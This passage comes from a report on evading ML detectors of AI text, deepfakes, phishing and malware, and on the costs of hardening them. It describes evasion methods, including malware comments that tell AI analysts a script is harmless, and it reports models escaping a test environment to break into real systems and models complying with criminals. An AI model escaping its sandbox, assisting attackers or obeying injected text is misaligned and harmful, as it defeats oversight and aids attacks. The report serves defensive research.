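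A more deliberate attacker can use one detector as a guide to evading others. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase 2,000 AI texts, choosing the words that a detector under the attacker's control rated most human. They tested the paraphrases on eight detectors, each set to a 1% false alarm rate. Two of these look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a language model's provider plants in its word choices, and their detection rates fell from 100% to 13% and 29%. The detection rate of MAGE, the strongest of the other detectors, fell from 77% to 14%. GPT-4o rated the quality of 87% of such paraphrases as 4 or 5 out of 5.

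Across the eight detectors, detection fell by an average of 88% of its original level, compared with 30% for ordinary paraphrasing. This average can mislead because four of the eight caught fewer than one text in five before the attack. A detector whose detection rate falls from 16% to zero counts as a 100% drop, though the rate fell by only 16 percentage points.

Ordinary paraphrasing lowers detection less than it used to. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors, again at a 1% false alarm rate. One of them, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two language models. One pass through a well-known paraphrasing model lowered its detection rate only from 74% to 68%, while replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered it to 30%. Invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets also greatly reduced detection. The defender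 could reverse nearly all of that effect by cleaning the text first, but such cleaning cannot recover the original words from synonyms.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that light edits by a small language model did not make AI text harder to detect, apparently because the edits added traces of their own. Heavy rewriting cut one detector's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

Shill and Nandi also found that the AUROC (area under the ROC curve), a common measure of detectors, can rise even when a detector catches fewer fakes at a fixed threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item, so guessing gives 50%. Paraphrasing raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at their existing thresholds.

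### Images and phishing

An attacker with full access to an image detector can defeat it almost completely. *RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images against small changes to the pixels. The AUROC fell to 0.00 for five of them and to 0.05 or less for the other two, which means the detectors almost always scored an altered fake as more likely to be real than a real photograph. Attacks built against one detector worked mainly on others with a similar design. For two of the seven, the attacks built against them fooled other detectors at most 34.5% and 18.5% of the time, respectively.

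An attacker can get around that limit by targeting many detectors at once. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026), an entry to the ImageCLEF competition, targeted 12 detectors and allowed for the compression of images online. At least 95% of its images evaded 15 of the 17 detectors in the evaluation.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) describes an attacker who reduces detectors to about 50% accuracy without knowing the target's training data or method. The detection rate is hard to infer from that figure because the attack altered real images as well as fakes, and the detectors ended up putting nearly every image in one class. A detector that calls every image fake catches all the fakes but still scores 50% on a balanced test.

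In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used commercial chatbots to make fake faces more realistic, which also let the faces evade leading detectors. Two commercial face recognition services still matched the altered faces to the same person, as an impostor would need.

The evidence on phishing is less exact. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) reports that every detector tested did worse when a language model reworded phishing emails, though detectors that were themselves language models held up better than older kinds. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites one earlier study in which over 90% of altered spam got past the filter, and another in which over 70% of phishing emails written by chatbots did. These figures count messages that got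 past the filter, but an attacker earns nothing from a phishing message until someone acts on it.

### Where evasion is easy and where it is hard

The table lists results that give a detection rate both before and after evasion.

| Attack | What the attacker had | Before | After | Check that the attack still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text, Karr and colleagues | A commercial humanizer | 86.5% and 61.6% | 3.4% and 3.9% | None |
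| AI text, Cheng and colleagues, MAGE detector | A different detector | 77% | 14% | A language model rated the quality |
| Malware imports, Dautartas and colleagues | Features, training data and scores | 87.5% | 30% with 20 imports | The attack removes no imports |
| Malware behaviour, Digregorio and colleagues, unseen detector | A different detector | 100%, by selection | 37% to 53% | Repeated runs, with 89% of programs unchanged in function |

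This order depends more on how much of the detector's evidence the attacker can change without weakening the attack than on how much the attacker knows about the detector. The attacker with the least knowledge, who simply bought a humanizer, did best. A text detector relies on wording, which an attacker can change with synonyms while keeping the message. Tiny changes to an image's pixels also leave its meaning intact. Malware authors have less freedom because they can usually only add to a program, though an unused import is easy to add. A behavioural detector restricts them further because each added call must actually run.

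Payment fraud should be even harder to disguise, since a fraudster who lowers the amount to avoid an alarm also earns less. Phishing falls in between, since attackers can change the wording but must still include a link or a request. This ranking is only approximate because the experiments used different thresholds and data. The studies that reported the largest falls in detection also tended to check least whether the attack had kept its value to the attacker.

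### Drift without an opponent

Detection also gets worse when nobody is trying to evade it. People install new software and criminals adopt new tools for their own convenience, so events stop resembling the ones a detector was trained on. This is called drift, and its effect can be large. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors of fake video, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUROC was between 76% and 94% on another collection of manipulated faces, but between 44% and 70% on clips from seven recent video generators. Nobody had altered those clips to fool a detector, but they were fully synthetic scenes, a kind of fake that the training data did not contain.

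Testing an old detector on new attacks altered for evasion overstates the effect of evasion, because drift accounts for part of the fall in detection. Digregorio and colleagues guarded against this by choosing malware from about the same period as the training data and discarding any that the detector already missed. A defender can separate the two effects by testing the detector on old attacks, unaltered new attacks, and new attacks altered for evasion. If the detection rates were 99%, 80% and 40%, drift would account for 19 percentage points of the fall and evasion for 40.

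The distinction matters because retraining on recent examples helps against drift until conditions change again, whereas an attacker can study the retrained detector and respond to it. In practice the two are often hard to tell apart, since a new video generator that people adopt for its picture quality also happens to produce fakes that old detectors miss.

Drift can also affect harmless events, which evasion normally does not. The detectors in the study by Karr and colleagues flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 15% and 9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the later authors had probably used AI to polish their writing, but Karr and colleagues could not tell how many. For the organisation in the daily example, a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% would cost another 200,000 dollars a day, about as much as a 20-point fall in the detection rate.

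Some defenders run a separate drift detector, which sends files unlike the training data to an analyst. Malware then has to get past the main detector without being flagged by the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested such pairs on Windows and Android malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Their attacker knew 10% of the training files, used them to build a substitute model, and looked for a single set of changes to apply to all the malware. Against the main detector alone, changes designed on a substitute of the same type got 78% of the Windows malware through at the smallest permitted size of change and all of it at the larger sizes. For Android malware, the range was 72% to 99%.

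Larger changes to a file could make the attack less successful when a drift detector was in place. The drift detector CADE measures how far a file lies from the centres of the harmless and malicious groups, and large changes produced files that belonged to neither. Transcendent measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the groups. It rated files far on the harmless side as quite normal, so some large changes that failed against CADE succeeded against Transcendent.

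Two assumptions limit what a defender can take from these results. Yang and colleagues changed feature values and assumed that working files with those values exist, which for Windows limited them to 17 of 2,381 features. They also assumed that an analyst would inspect a large share of the files, the 500 most unusual out of 6,212 for Windows and out of 4,103 for Android. At the Windows rate, the organisation with a million events a day would inspect about 80,000 of them daily, at a cost of 1.6 million dollars a day.

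### What laboratory tests leave out

Most organisations have more than one line of defence. Malware with 20 extra imports may pass a scan of the file and still be detected when it runs. If one detector catches 30% of attacks and a second catches half of the rest, together they catch 65%. That calculation assumes the detectors fail independently, which is optimistic. In the VirusTotal test, after one kind of change to the files, more than half of the engines that had flagged the originals no longer did, although different companies had built them.

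Layers of detection help most when they rely on different evidence. Wang and colleagues compared five detectors on texts that a humanizer had rewritten, with thresholds set to a 5% false alarm rate. Four caught between 5% and 20% of the texts. The fifth, a general-purpose model that was simply asked who had produced the text, caught 57%. A humanizer built to evade that model might lower that figure.

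Human review is another layer, and the value formula assumes that it never fails. Shykula and colleagues asked people to judge their video clips. The participants recognised 52.6% of the fakes and mistook 24% of the real clips for fakes. If the organisation's investigators recognised only 52.6% of the attacks that the detector flagged, it would still flag 99 a day, but the savings would fall from 990,000 to about 521,000 dollars, and the net value from 788,040 to about 319,000. Investigators should do better, because the participants saw only five seconds of silent video, whereas an investigator can phone the person who supposedly appears in it. For student work, Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories, which a humanizer does not supply.

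Laboratory tests also tend not to let defenders update their detectors. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of ten phishing detectors, ran each one as its makers had documented it, with no further training on the new messages. This makes the comparison fair, but a company that updates its filter every week may do better. And laboratory tests usually alter every attack, though many real attackers may not bother to.

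### What lost detection costs

With the prices from the daily example, the detector's value before running costs depends on the detection rate d as follows:

$$V = 998{,}000\,d - 199{,}980$$

The first term is the net saving from the attacks caught, and the second is the cost of the 9,999 false alarms.

| Detection rate | Daily value in dollars |
|---|---|
| 99% | 788,040 |
| 80% | 598,420 |
| 40% | 199,220 |
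| 20% | about 0 |
| 5% | −150,080 |

If evasion lowers the detection rate from 99% to 40%, the detector loses 60% of its detections but 75% of its value, because the savings fall while the cost of false alarms stays the same. At a detection rate of about 20%, the savings only just cover the false alarms, and below that the detector costs more than it saves, even if it is free to run. The import attack by Dautartas and colleagues would bring a detector with these costs to just above that break-even point with 20 imports and well below it with 50.

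These figures assume that every attacker evades. Suppose instead that 30% do, and that the detector catches 40% of their attacks and 95% of everyone else's. The average detection rate is then

$$0.7 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 78.5\%$$

and the daily value is 583,450 dollars, compared with 748,120 if nobody evaded. Each further 10% of attackers who take up evasion costs the organisation about 55,000 dollars a day.

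This average weights all attacks equally, but attackers who try to evade detection may be more capable than the rest. If each of their attacks did twice as much damage as other attacks, the detector would still catch 78.5% of attacks but prevent only 70% of the possible losses.

The organisation can tolerate more evaders when evasion works less well. If the detector catches 40% of evasive attacks, it covers the cost of its alarms even when every attacker evades. If it catches only 5% of evasive attacks but still catches 95% of the others, it breaks even when about 83% of attackers evade.

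## What evasion costs attackers and how often they use it

How many attackers try to evade detection depends on whether it is profitable. A criminal has to earn back the cost of evasion, and may make more money by attacking poorly defended targets without it.

### The four costs

Attackers pay a fixed cost to study the target and build tools, plus a cost for each attempt, such as computing time, a new account or a supplier's fee. A failed attempt may expose the method, and defenders who recognise it can block it everywhere. An attack toned down to avoid detection also earns less when it succeeds.

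Suppose a successful attack at full strength earns G. Plain attacks pass the detector with probability b. Evasive attacks pass with probability p, keep a share v of the gain and cost an extra k each. If each failed evasive attack exposes the method with probability e, and exposure ends its use, the method lasts for 1/((1 − p)e) attacks on average. Compared with the same number of plain attacks, it earns the attacker

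$$\frac{(pv - b)\,G - k}{(1-p)\,e} - F$$

where F is the fixed cost. Take G = 1,000 dollars, b = 5%, p = 60%, v = 80%, k = 10 dollars, e = 5% and F = 20,000 dollars. Each evasive attack then brings in 420 dollars more than a plain one, and the method lasts for 50 attacks, so the attacker gains 21,000 dollars and has 1,000 left after the fixed cost.

| Change to the example | Attacker's net gain from evasion in dollars |
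|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| No extra cost per attempt | 1,500 |
| Fixed cost halved to 10,000 dollars | 11,000 |
| 80% of evasive attacks pass | 38,000 |
| Failed attacks expose the method 10% of the time | −9,500 |
| Evasive attacks keep only 40% of the gain | −11,000 |

With a higher pass rate, more attacks succeed and fewer failures expose the method. The cost per attempt hardly matters here, though it would matter a great deal to a spammer whose messages earn a fraction of a cent each. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of evasion, since victims who discover a successful attack can also expose the method.

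### What AI has made cheaper

The evidence is clearest for the fixed cost. In June 2026 the security company Sophos described a criminal group that used AI agents to write, test and revise tools to evade endpoint detection software, which monitors programs on an organisation's computers. The group's system had nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 evasion techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026). Sophos (2026) linked the group to ransomware and data theft, and estimated that a human developer would have needed weeks to make the same revisions.

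The group's testing, which was meant to prevent exposure, led to its discovery. Sophos found the laboratory because a computer in a customer's network raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*. *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds* reports that the operation claimed rising success rates that the evidence did not support.

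Skill remains part of the fixed cost. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs of what criminals typed into AI coding tools. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that the models usually complied after little persuasion, and that one criminal switched to an uncensored model. Novices produced working but limited programs that they could not improve, while experts built sophisticated ones. The logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, so they may understate what the most skilled attackers can do.

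Faster development doesn't guarantee evasion. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes a developer who built seven versions of one ransomware program in six days, a pace that suggests help from a language model. The company's products flagged all seven. Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

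Those figures are limited because the customer records end in June 2025, before the more capable AI agents of the following year, and because the sample contains only malware that somebody had already found and connected to AI. Sophos later reviewed 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that were tagged for AI involvement, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. That count includes all uses of AI by attackers, not only evasion.

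AI also reduces the cost per attempt as models become cheaper to run. There is less evidence that it has reduced how much effectiveness attacks lose when they are changed to evade detection. Unit 42 argues that AI changes how attackers write malware but not what the malware does when it runs, so the same evidence is still available to behavioural detectors. Text is different, because a language model can reword a scam many times without removing the request that makes it work. Attackers who can afford to try more variants also increase their exposure, because they leave more failed attempts for defenders to find.

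### Real attackers mostly use simple means

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that criminals rarely use the mathematical attacks that fill the research literature. The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar that opened with a survey of machine-learning practitioners by Grosse and colleagues. Practitioners did not seem to think most of that literature described a problem they had, and several people from industry said that real attackers guess.

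Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for attacks that used gradients or inputs crafted to fool a model, and found none. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 web pages, so experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers inspected a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

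Both searches could easily miss the most successful evasions. Someone has to notice an attack before it can enter an incident database, and investigators can't tell from an altered file alone whether its author computed a gradient. The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it leaves out any page that the detector passed with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot prove their claim yet.

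Later work has found no counterexample in network intrusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and considers simple changes that require no knowledge of the model more practical. Outsiders can't inspect a company's network detector or query it and read its output. A detector that keeps changing is even harder to evade, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from a list kept by the US research organisation MITRE. It doubts them partly because academics staged some without malice and others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

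An attacker can optimise without gradients by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes. Gradients only make that search more efficient, so their absence from known incidents is weak evidence of how hard attackers search.

Finding an evasive input by querying a live service is harder than most experiments suggest. Studies have reported fooling image models more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the experiments. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as layered, with the first layers blocking attacks that depend on volume, such as repeated queries. Facebook's response combines several layers and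 arrives after a delay, so a spammer learns little from any one message.

Counting queries also leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past an unseen detector with as few queries as possible. The winner needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing. A criminal who values speed might well prefer the third-place team's method.

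Attackers can also exploit other people's reputations. Brown (2026), in *Parasitizing trust*, reports that Talos saw criminals abuse more than 25 legitimate platforms in a year, including collaboration, file-sharing and payment services. A message sent through such a platform comes from a trusted sender, so the attacker gets the benefit of mimicry without making the attack less aggressive. One fake recipe application in Unit 42's data carried a company's valid digital signature, which at first kept file scans from flagging it. It reached more than 50 organisations before behavioural analysis and a sandbox test exposed it. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) also lists widespread use of malware that contacts IP addresses directly, which avoids domain-name monitoring.

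The share of all attacks that evade a detector remains unknown, because defenders cannot count the attacks they never notice.

### Malware written for AI readers

Defenders increasingly have a language model read the text inside suspicious files, and some malware authors have responded by trying to mislead the model. In September, *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presented a toolkit that Talos built to find and track malware that involves AI. In October, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reported 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, in four families, with added text meant to mislead an AI analyst.

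The earliest was Fruitshell, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment telling AI models that the script is harmless mathematics and needs no analysis. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) reported that Google included Fruitshell among five malware families with new AI features. Over 15 months, at least four other actors copied the comment word for word into nine more scripts, some far more advanced than the original.

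The best of these techniques steered the AI's analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. That is a high success rate for a sentence or two that takes almost no effort to write. But the text must be in plain language for the language model to read it, so a defender can search for it. Fetterman advises developers to build AI tools that treat text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

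Suppose a language model misses 10% of plain malware, and adding text to the malware makes the model miss 35% of what it would otherwise catch. The share it misses then rises to 41.5%. If some defenders also search for such text and catch every file that contains it, adding the text helps the attacker only if fewer than about 76% of defenders do so.

The 84 samples do not show how common the practice is, because Talos hunts for this kind of text and gives no total number of files for comparison. The 35% also does not apply to defences with several layers.

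### Services that sell evasion

Criminals can pay to test privately whether security products detect their malware. A counter-antivirus service runs the malware through many products and reports which ones flag it, without passing the file on to the products' makers. Crypting services disguise malware so that fewer products recognise it.

On 27 May 2025, US authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains and a server used for such services. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* says that investigators made undercover purchases and linked the services to known ransomware groups through email addresses and other data. According to The Record, Dutch police described one of the services, AVCheck, as among the largest counter-antivirus services that criminals used internationally, and called crypting an "essential step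 in deploying malware".

Attackers pay to test their malware against detectors, which is evidence that detectors impose a real cost, since nobody would pay to test against products that never stopped malware. It also suggests that many attackers find evasion cheaper to buy than to develop. A specialist who spends 20,000 dollars developing a method can recover the money by selling it to 100 customers for 200 dollars each. However, one careless customer can expose the method that all of them are using.

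In the earlier example, if private testing raises the pass rate from 60% to 80%, the attacker would pay up to 370 dollars per attack for it. Competition between suppliers could push the market price much lower, so that price would show only the minimum the service is worth to buyers. The Department of Justice gave no prices, and academic papers seldom do. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, which covered only expenses, and none counted people's time.

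Police action can make evasion harder by removing suppliers and leaving customers unsure who runs the rest. The size of this effect is unclear because the department's announcement contains no figures on malware detection before and after the seizure. Criminals may also replace a seized service with a private laboratory like the one Sophos found, and AI has made such laboratories cheaper to build. Police then have no central supplier to shut down, though security software on the test machines may still send data to its maker.

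### Who learns faster

Sophos argues that AI agents lower the barrier to sophisticated attacks. In the example, halving the fixed cost turns a barely profitable method into a clearly profitable one. *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) argues that defenders still have a large advantage because they can learn from bulk data, and concludes that self-evolving malware "loses before it trains". A defender can train a model on stored records as often as necessary, whereas malware that adapts by trial and error has to run on a defended machine for each attempt. Luo estimates the defender's advantage in learning throughput at 10,000 to 100,000 to one.

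Luo built both the malware and the detector. The malware could vary its timing, names and location on the disk. The detector learned how a computer normally behaves and killed processes it identified as malicious. The defender had 884,000 records of harmless events, while the attacker learned only whether a variant had survived each ten-minute round. Luo does not show how the ratio was calculated, but the laboratory's log held 77 entries, and 884,000 divided by 77 is about 11,500.

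These numbers measure different things. The defender learns a little about normal behaviour from a harmless event but nothing directly about the next attack, whereas the attacker learns from a trial whether a particular attack works. If an attacker has 1,000 possible settings in order, and the detector flags everything above one of them, the attacker can find that limit in ten trials by halving the range each time, regardless of the defender's 884,000 records.

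Luo also assumes that the attacker must test on live targets, one trial at a time. But attackers who can obtain the detector can test privately and in parallel, as Luo did. Luo trained the malware on eight cloned machines and later tested it on an isolated machine with four existing security products, with Microsoft's reporting to its cloud service turned off. None of the four detected it. At ten minutes per trial, eight machines can run 1,152 trials a day, and 1,000 rented machines can run 144,000. With 1,000 machines, the defender's 884,000 records would be only about six times one day's trials. The assumption is more reasonable for a bank's fraud model, which runs on the bank's own servers, or for a detector that adjusts itself to each machine, as Luo's does.

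The argument also applies mainly to malware that learns by blind selection. Luo concedes that human intruders are an exception because they can judge a plan before trying it. The most capable intruders still work by hand, which Luo cites as support for the theory. But AI agents can also draw on general knowledge before they act. Biasini points to a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which AI models escaped their test environment and broke into real systems at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, without a person directing each step. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test.

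Luo's own results show that a few trials can be enough to evade a detector. The detector eliminated all nine variants in an early round. By the fourth generation, after Luo had let the malware vary two previously fixed settings, one variant completed its tasks and went undetected in all three of its runs. Three runs is a small sample, since a variant with an even chance of surviving each run would survive all three one time in eight. The survivor took 122 steps, against 147 for Luo's comparison variant, so evasion may have reduced its activity by about 17%.

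The defender's stored data also becomes less useful over time. On public records from another set of computers, Luo's detector raised no false alarms on harmless events from the training period, but it flagged 5% to 24% of harmless events about a week later. For the organisation in the daily example, investigating even 5% would cost as much as stopping all 100 attacks would save. The detector caught 63% of the attack events on average, but only 23% and 42% on the two computers where the intruders behaved most like ordinary users.

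Two of Luo's other arguments do not depend on the ratio. A defender can set up decoy machines that let an attack appear to succeed, and so teach the attacker the wrong lesson. Each update to a detector can also make attackers' knowledge of the previous version obsolete. In the example, updates that cut the method's average life from 50 attacks to 25 would turn the attacker's gain of 1,000 dollars into a loss of 9,500 dollars. If AI also halved the fixed cost, the attacker would gain 500 dollars.

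## What hardening a detector costs and when it pays

A defender can respond to evasion by hardening the detector, which means changing it so that evasion succeeds less often. This nearly always has drawbacks. Hardened detectors tend to make more mistakes on ordinary events, and some also take longer to train, need more labelled examples or run more slowly. Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how serious these drawbacks are, how many attackers use evasion, and how much more harm a missed attack does than a false alarm.

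### Training on evasive samples

The most direct method is adversarial training. The defender attacks the detector, labels the evasive samples as malicious, adds them to the training data and retrains it. The retrained detector has weaknesses of its own, so the defender repeats the process.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, hardened seven Android malware detectors. Their attack program learns by trial and error which code fragments from harmless apps to add to a piece of malware. They gave it full access to each detector and retrained the detector on every evasive sample it found, for 15 rounds. Before hardening, an attack trained against the original detectors evaded them 99.9% of the time. Afterward, a freshly trained attack succeeded 9.9% of the time, and an older attack not used in the hardening succeeded 16.3% of the time.

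Hardening with the older attack worked much less well. The detectors still missed 35.6% of malware altered by that attack and 62.4% of malware altered by the new one. The older attack always adds whichever fragment lowers the score most, so it keeps adding the same few fragments, and the detector learns to resist mostly those.

Hardening lowered accuracy at first. The average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, fell from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month of use. Over three years without updates, the hardened detectors scored slightly higher than the originals, at 29.5% against 26.7%. McFadden and colleagues think the extra variants in the training data helped a little as malware changed.

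The protection also depends on the defender anticipating what attackers will use. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of their code fragments. The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when it was limited to that half and 91.3% when it could use all of them. Real attackers can take fragments from any harmless app.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found similar limits in a Windows malware detector that its operator updates every month. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies the image. One attack, PGD, uses the detector's gradient to alter only the image. The other, MalGuise, reroutes function calls inside the program and needs only the detector's scores. The table gives averages over five months, at false alarm rates between 0.5% and 2%.

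| What the detector trained on | Large PGD changes that evade it | MalGuise files that evade it | Detection rate on unaltered malware | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files only | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Small PGD changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Large PGD changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise versions of new malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
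| MalGuise versions of new and old malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Training on small PGD changes cut the success rate of such changes from 100% to 3.2%, but helped much less against large ones. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD, and training against PGD gave little or none from MalGuise. Adding MalGuise versions of the old malware was not worthwhile, because it took 77 times as long as ordinary training and lost more than half of the detections, but reduced evasion by only two percentage points.

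Hardening a detector can also make it less accurate on harmless files. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when the training samples had up to ten altered bytes, and below 90% when they had up to 15. For the organisation with a million events a day, a two-percentage-point rise in the false alarm rate would cost about 400,000 dollars a day.

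### Features that are costly to change

Adversarial training leaves attackers free to look for changes that the defender missed. A stricter approach is to build a monotone detector, in which adding a feature to a program never lowers its score. This makes additions useless for evasion, and malware authors can usually only add to a program.

Suppose a detector gives an app 5 points for sending premium-rate texts, subtracts 1 point for each common harmless library, and flags any app with more than 2 points. An attacker can evade it by adding three libraries. If the detector stopped making these deductions, the attacker would have to give up the texts, which earn the money. But the detector would then also flag an honest parking app that charges by text and used to pass because of its libraries.

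Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested five monotone Android detectors against five attacks that add code, including one with full knowledge of the model. No attack succeeded even once. But the monotone detectors' F1 scores were 18% to 65% lower than those of their unrestricted counterparts.

The monotone design that Herzog and colleagues prefer uses the strongest evidence of each kind rather than the sum of all the evidence. It also processes feature names as text, so it can use features that did not exist when it was trained. Without evasion, its F1 score was 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for an unrestricted version. The researchers then altered every piece of malware and updated both detectors monthly. The unrestricted version fell to 36.7%, or to 30.3% when the attacker kept adding code until the detector's confidence was too high for the file to be sent to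 an analyst. The monotone version stayed at 38.4%. The restriction lowered the F1 score by about ten points when nobody evaded and raised it by about two to eight points when everybody did. The comparison favours the monotone version because it leaves out attackers who remove or disguise features.

### Combining detectors

A defender can also make attackers get past several detectors. If an alarm from any one of them counts, their false alarms add up. Two detectors with a false alarm rate of 1% each could together flag up to 2% of harmless events. Using several detectors also takes more time.

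*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs in 37 versions of a three-layer detector, all set to a false alarm rate of about 1%. The first layer looks for known signatures and takes hundredths of a second. The second uses a model to examine the file without running it and takes a fraction of a second. The third runs the program in an emulator and examines its behaviour, which takes about eight seconds.

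In the standard version, most harmless files go through all three layers, and the average file takes at least four seconds. At that speed, scanning a million files a day would take about 46 machines running continuously. Other versions were about ten times as fast because they let the second layer clear files it rated very likely harmless. The quickest of these to train used only 3,373 emulator reports for its third layer, compared with 67,611 in the standard version. It avoided most of the 100 or more hours of preparation and still caught about 96% of unaltered malware.

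These savings made evasion easier. Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malware files, assuming attackers with four levels of knowledge about the system, and the standard version resisted best or joint best at almost every level. In the version that was quickest to train, an altered file never reached the emulator if the second layer classified it as harmless. The third layer, trained on so few reports, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. A version with less aggressive filtering was still among the quickest to train, and its detection rate under attack was on average less than 10% below the standard version's.

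None of the attacks tried to disguise what the malware did in the emulator, so the results probably overstate how well every version resists evasion. Because evasive files reach the emulator more often than ordinary malware, even a failed attack can slow the whole system down.

### Certified bounds

All of these results come from particular attacks, and a new attack may do better. A certificate is a proof that no change below a given size can alter the verdict on a given input. The most widely applicable technique is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. A small change to the input can shift the vote only slightly, so a clear majority guarantees the verdict for some distance around the input. *Position* (2025) gives that distance as

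$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where σ is the size of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, with a margin for sampling error, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With two classes and σ = 0.5, a verdict that wins 61% of the vote is safe against any change of length up to 0.14. One that wins 80% is safe up to 0.42.

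Certification slows a detector down. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that, in experiments on images, certifying 70% of images at a distance of 0.14 took 2,000 runs of the model per image. The paper also introduces a substitute that takes 51 runs and certifies 56% of images, but with a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of all inputs will receive a certificate even though an attacker has changed their verdict. This guarantee is of little use when attacks are rare. In the daily example, attacks are 0.01% of events, so all of them could get through without exceeding the 5%. The defender would have to calibrate the method on attacks alone and hope that future attacks resembled them.

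Certified robustness is also a conservative estimate. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness was up to 30 percentage points higher than certified robustness, partly because the measured figure leaves out events that the detector already got wrong. Researchers have adapted smoothing to malware, for example by classifying files in chunks (*Towards Certified Malware Detection*, 2026). But a certificate covers only changes up to a certain size, and malware authors can often add far more than that.

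### Frequent retraining

Retraining on recent events counters drift but does little against evasion unless the new examples include evasive ones. McFadden and colleagues updated their detectors every month for three years with 400 newly labelled apps, choosing those the detectors had classified with the least confidence. This raised the average F1 score from 26.7% to 49.8%, but an attack prepared at the start still succeeded 98.2% of the time. When they started from hardened detectors and also trained on evasive versions of each month's malware, the attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time, with an F1 score of 49.0%. However, the attack never changed during the three years.

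Labels are the main running cost. Li and colleagues used 500 labels a month because the detector became unusable at low false alarm rates with fewer. If an analyst needs two hours to examine a program, 400 labels take 800 hours, the full-time work of about five people. At 100 dollars an hour, that costs 80,000 dollars a month. The organisation in the example would recover this by catching about eight more attacks.

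### Whether to harden at all

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, treat hardening as a game. The defender chooses between an ordinary model and a hardened one. At the same time, the attacker chooses whether to manipulate the inputs under their control. The defender wants the highest correct classification rate:

$$\text{CCR} = (1-r)\,a + r\,b$$

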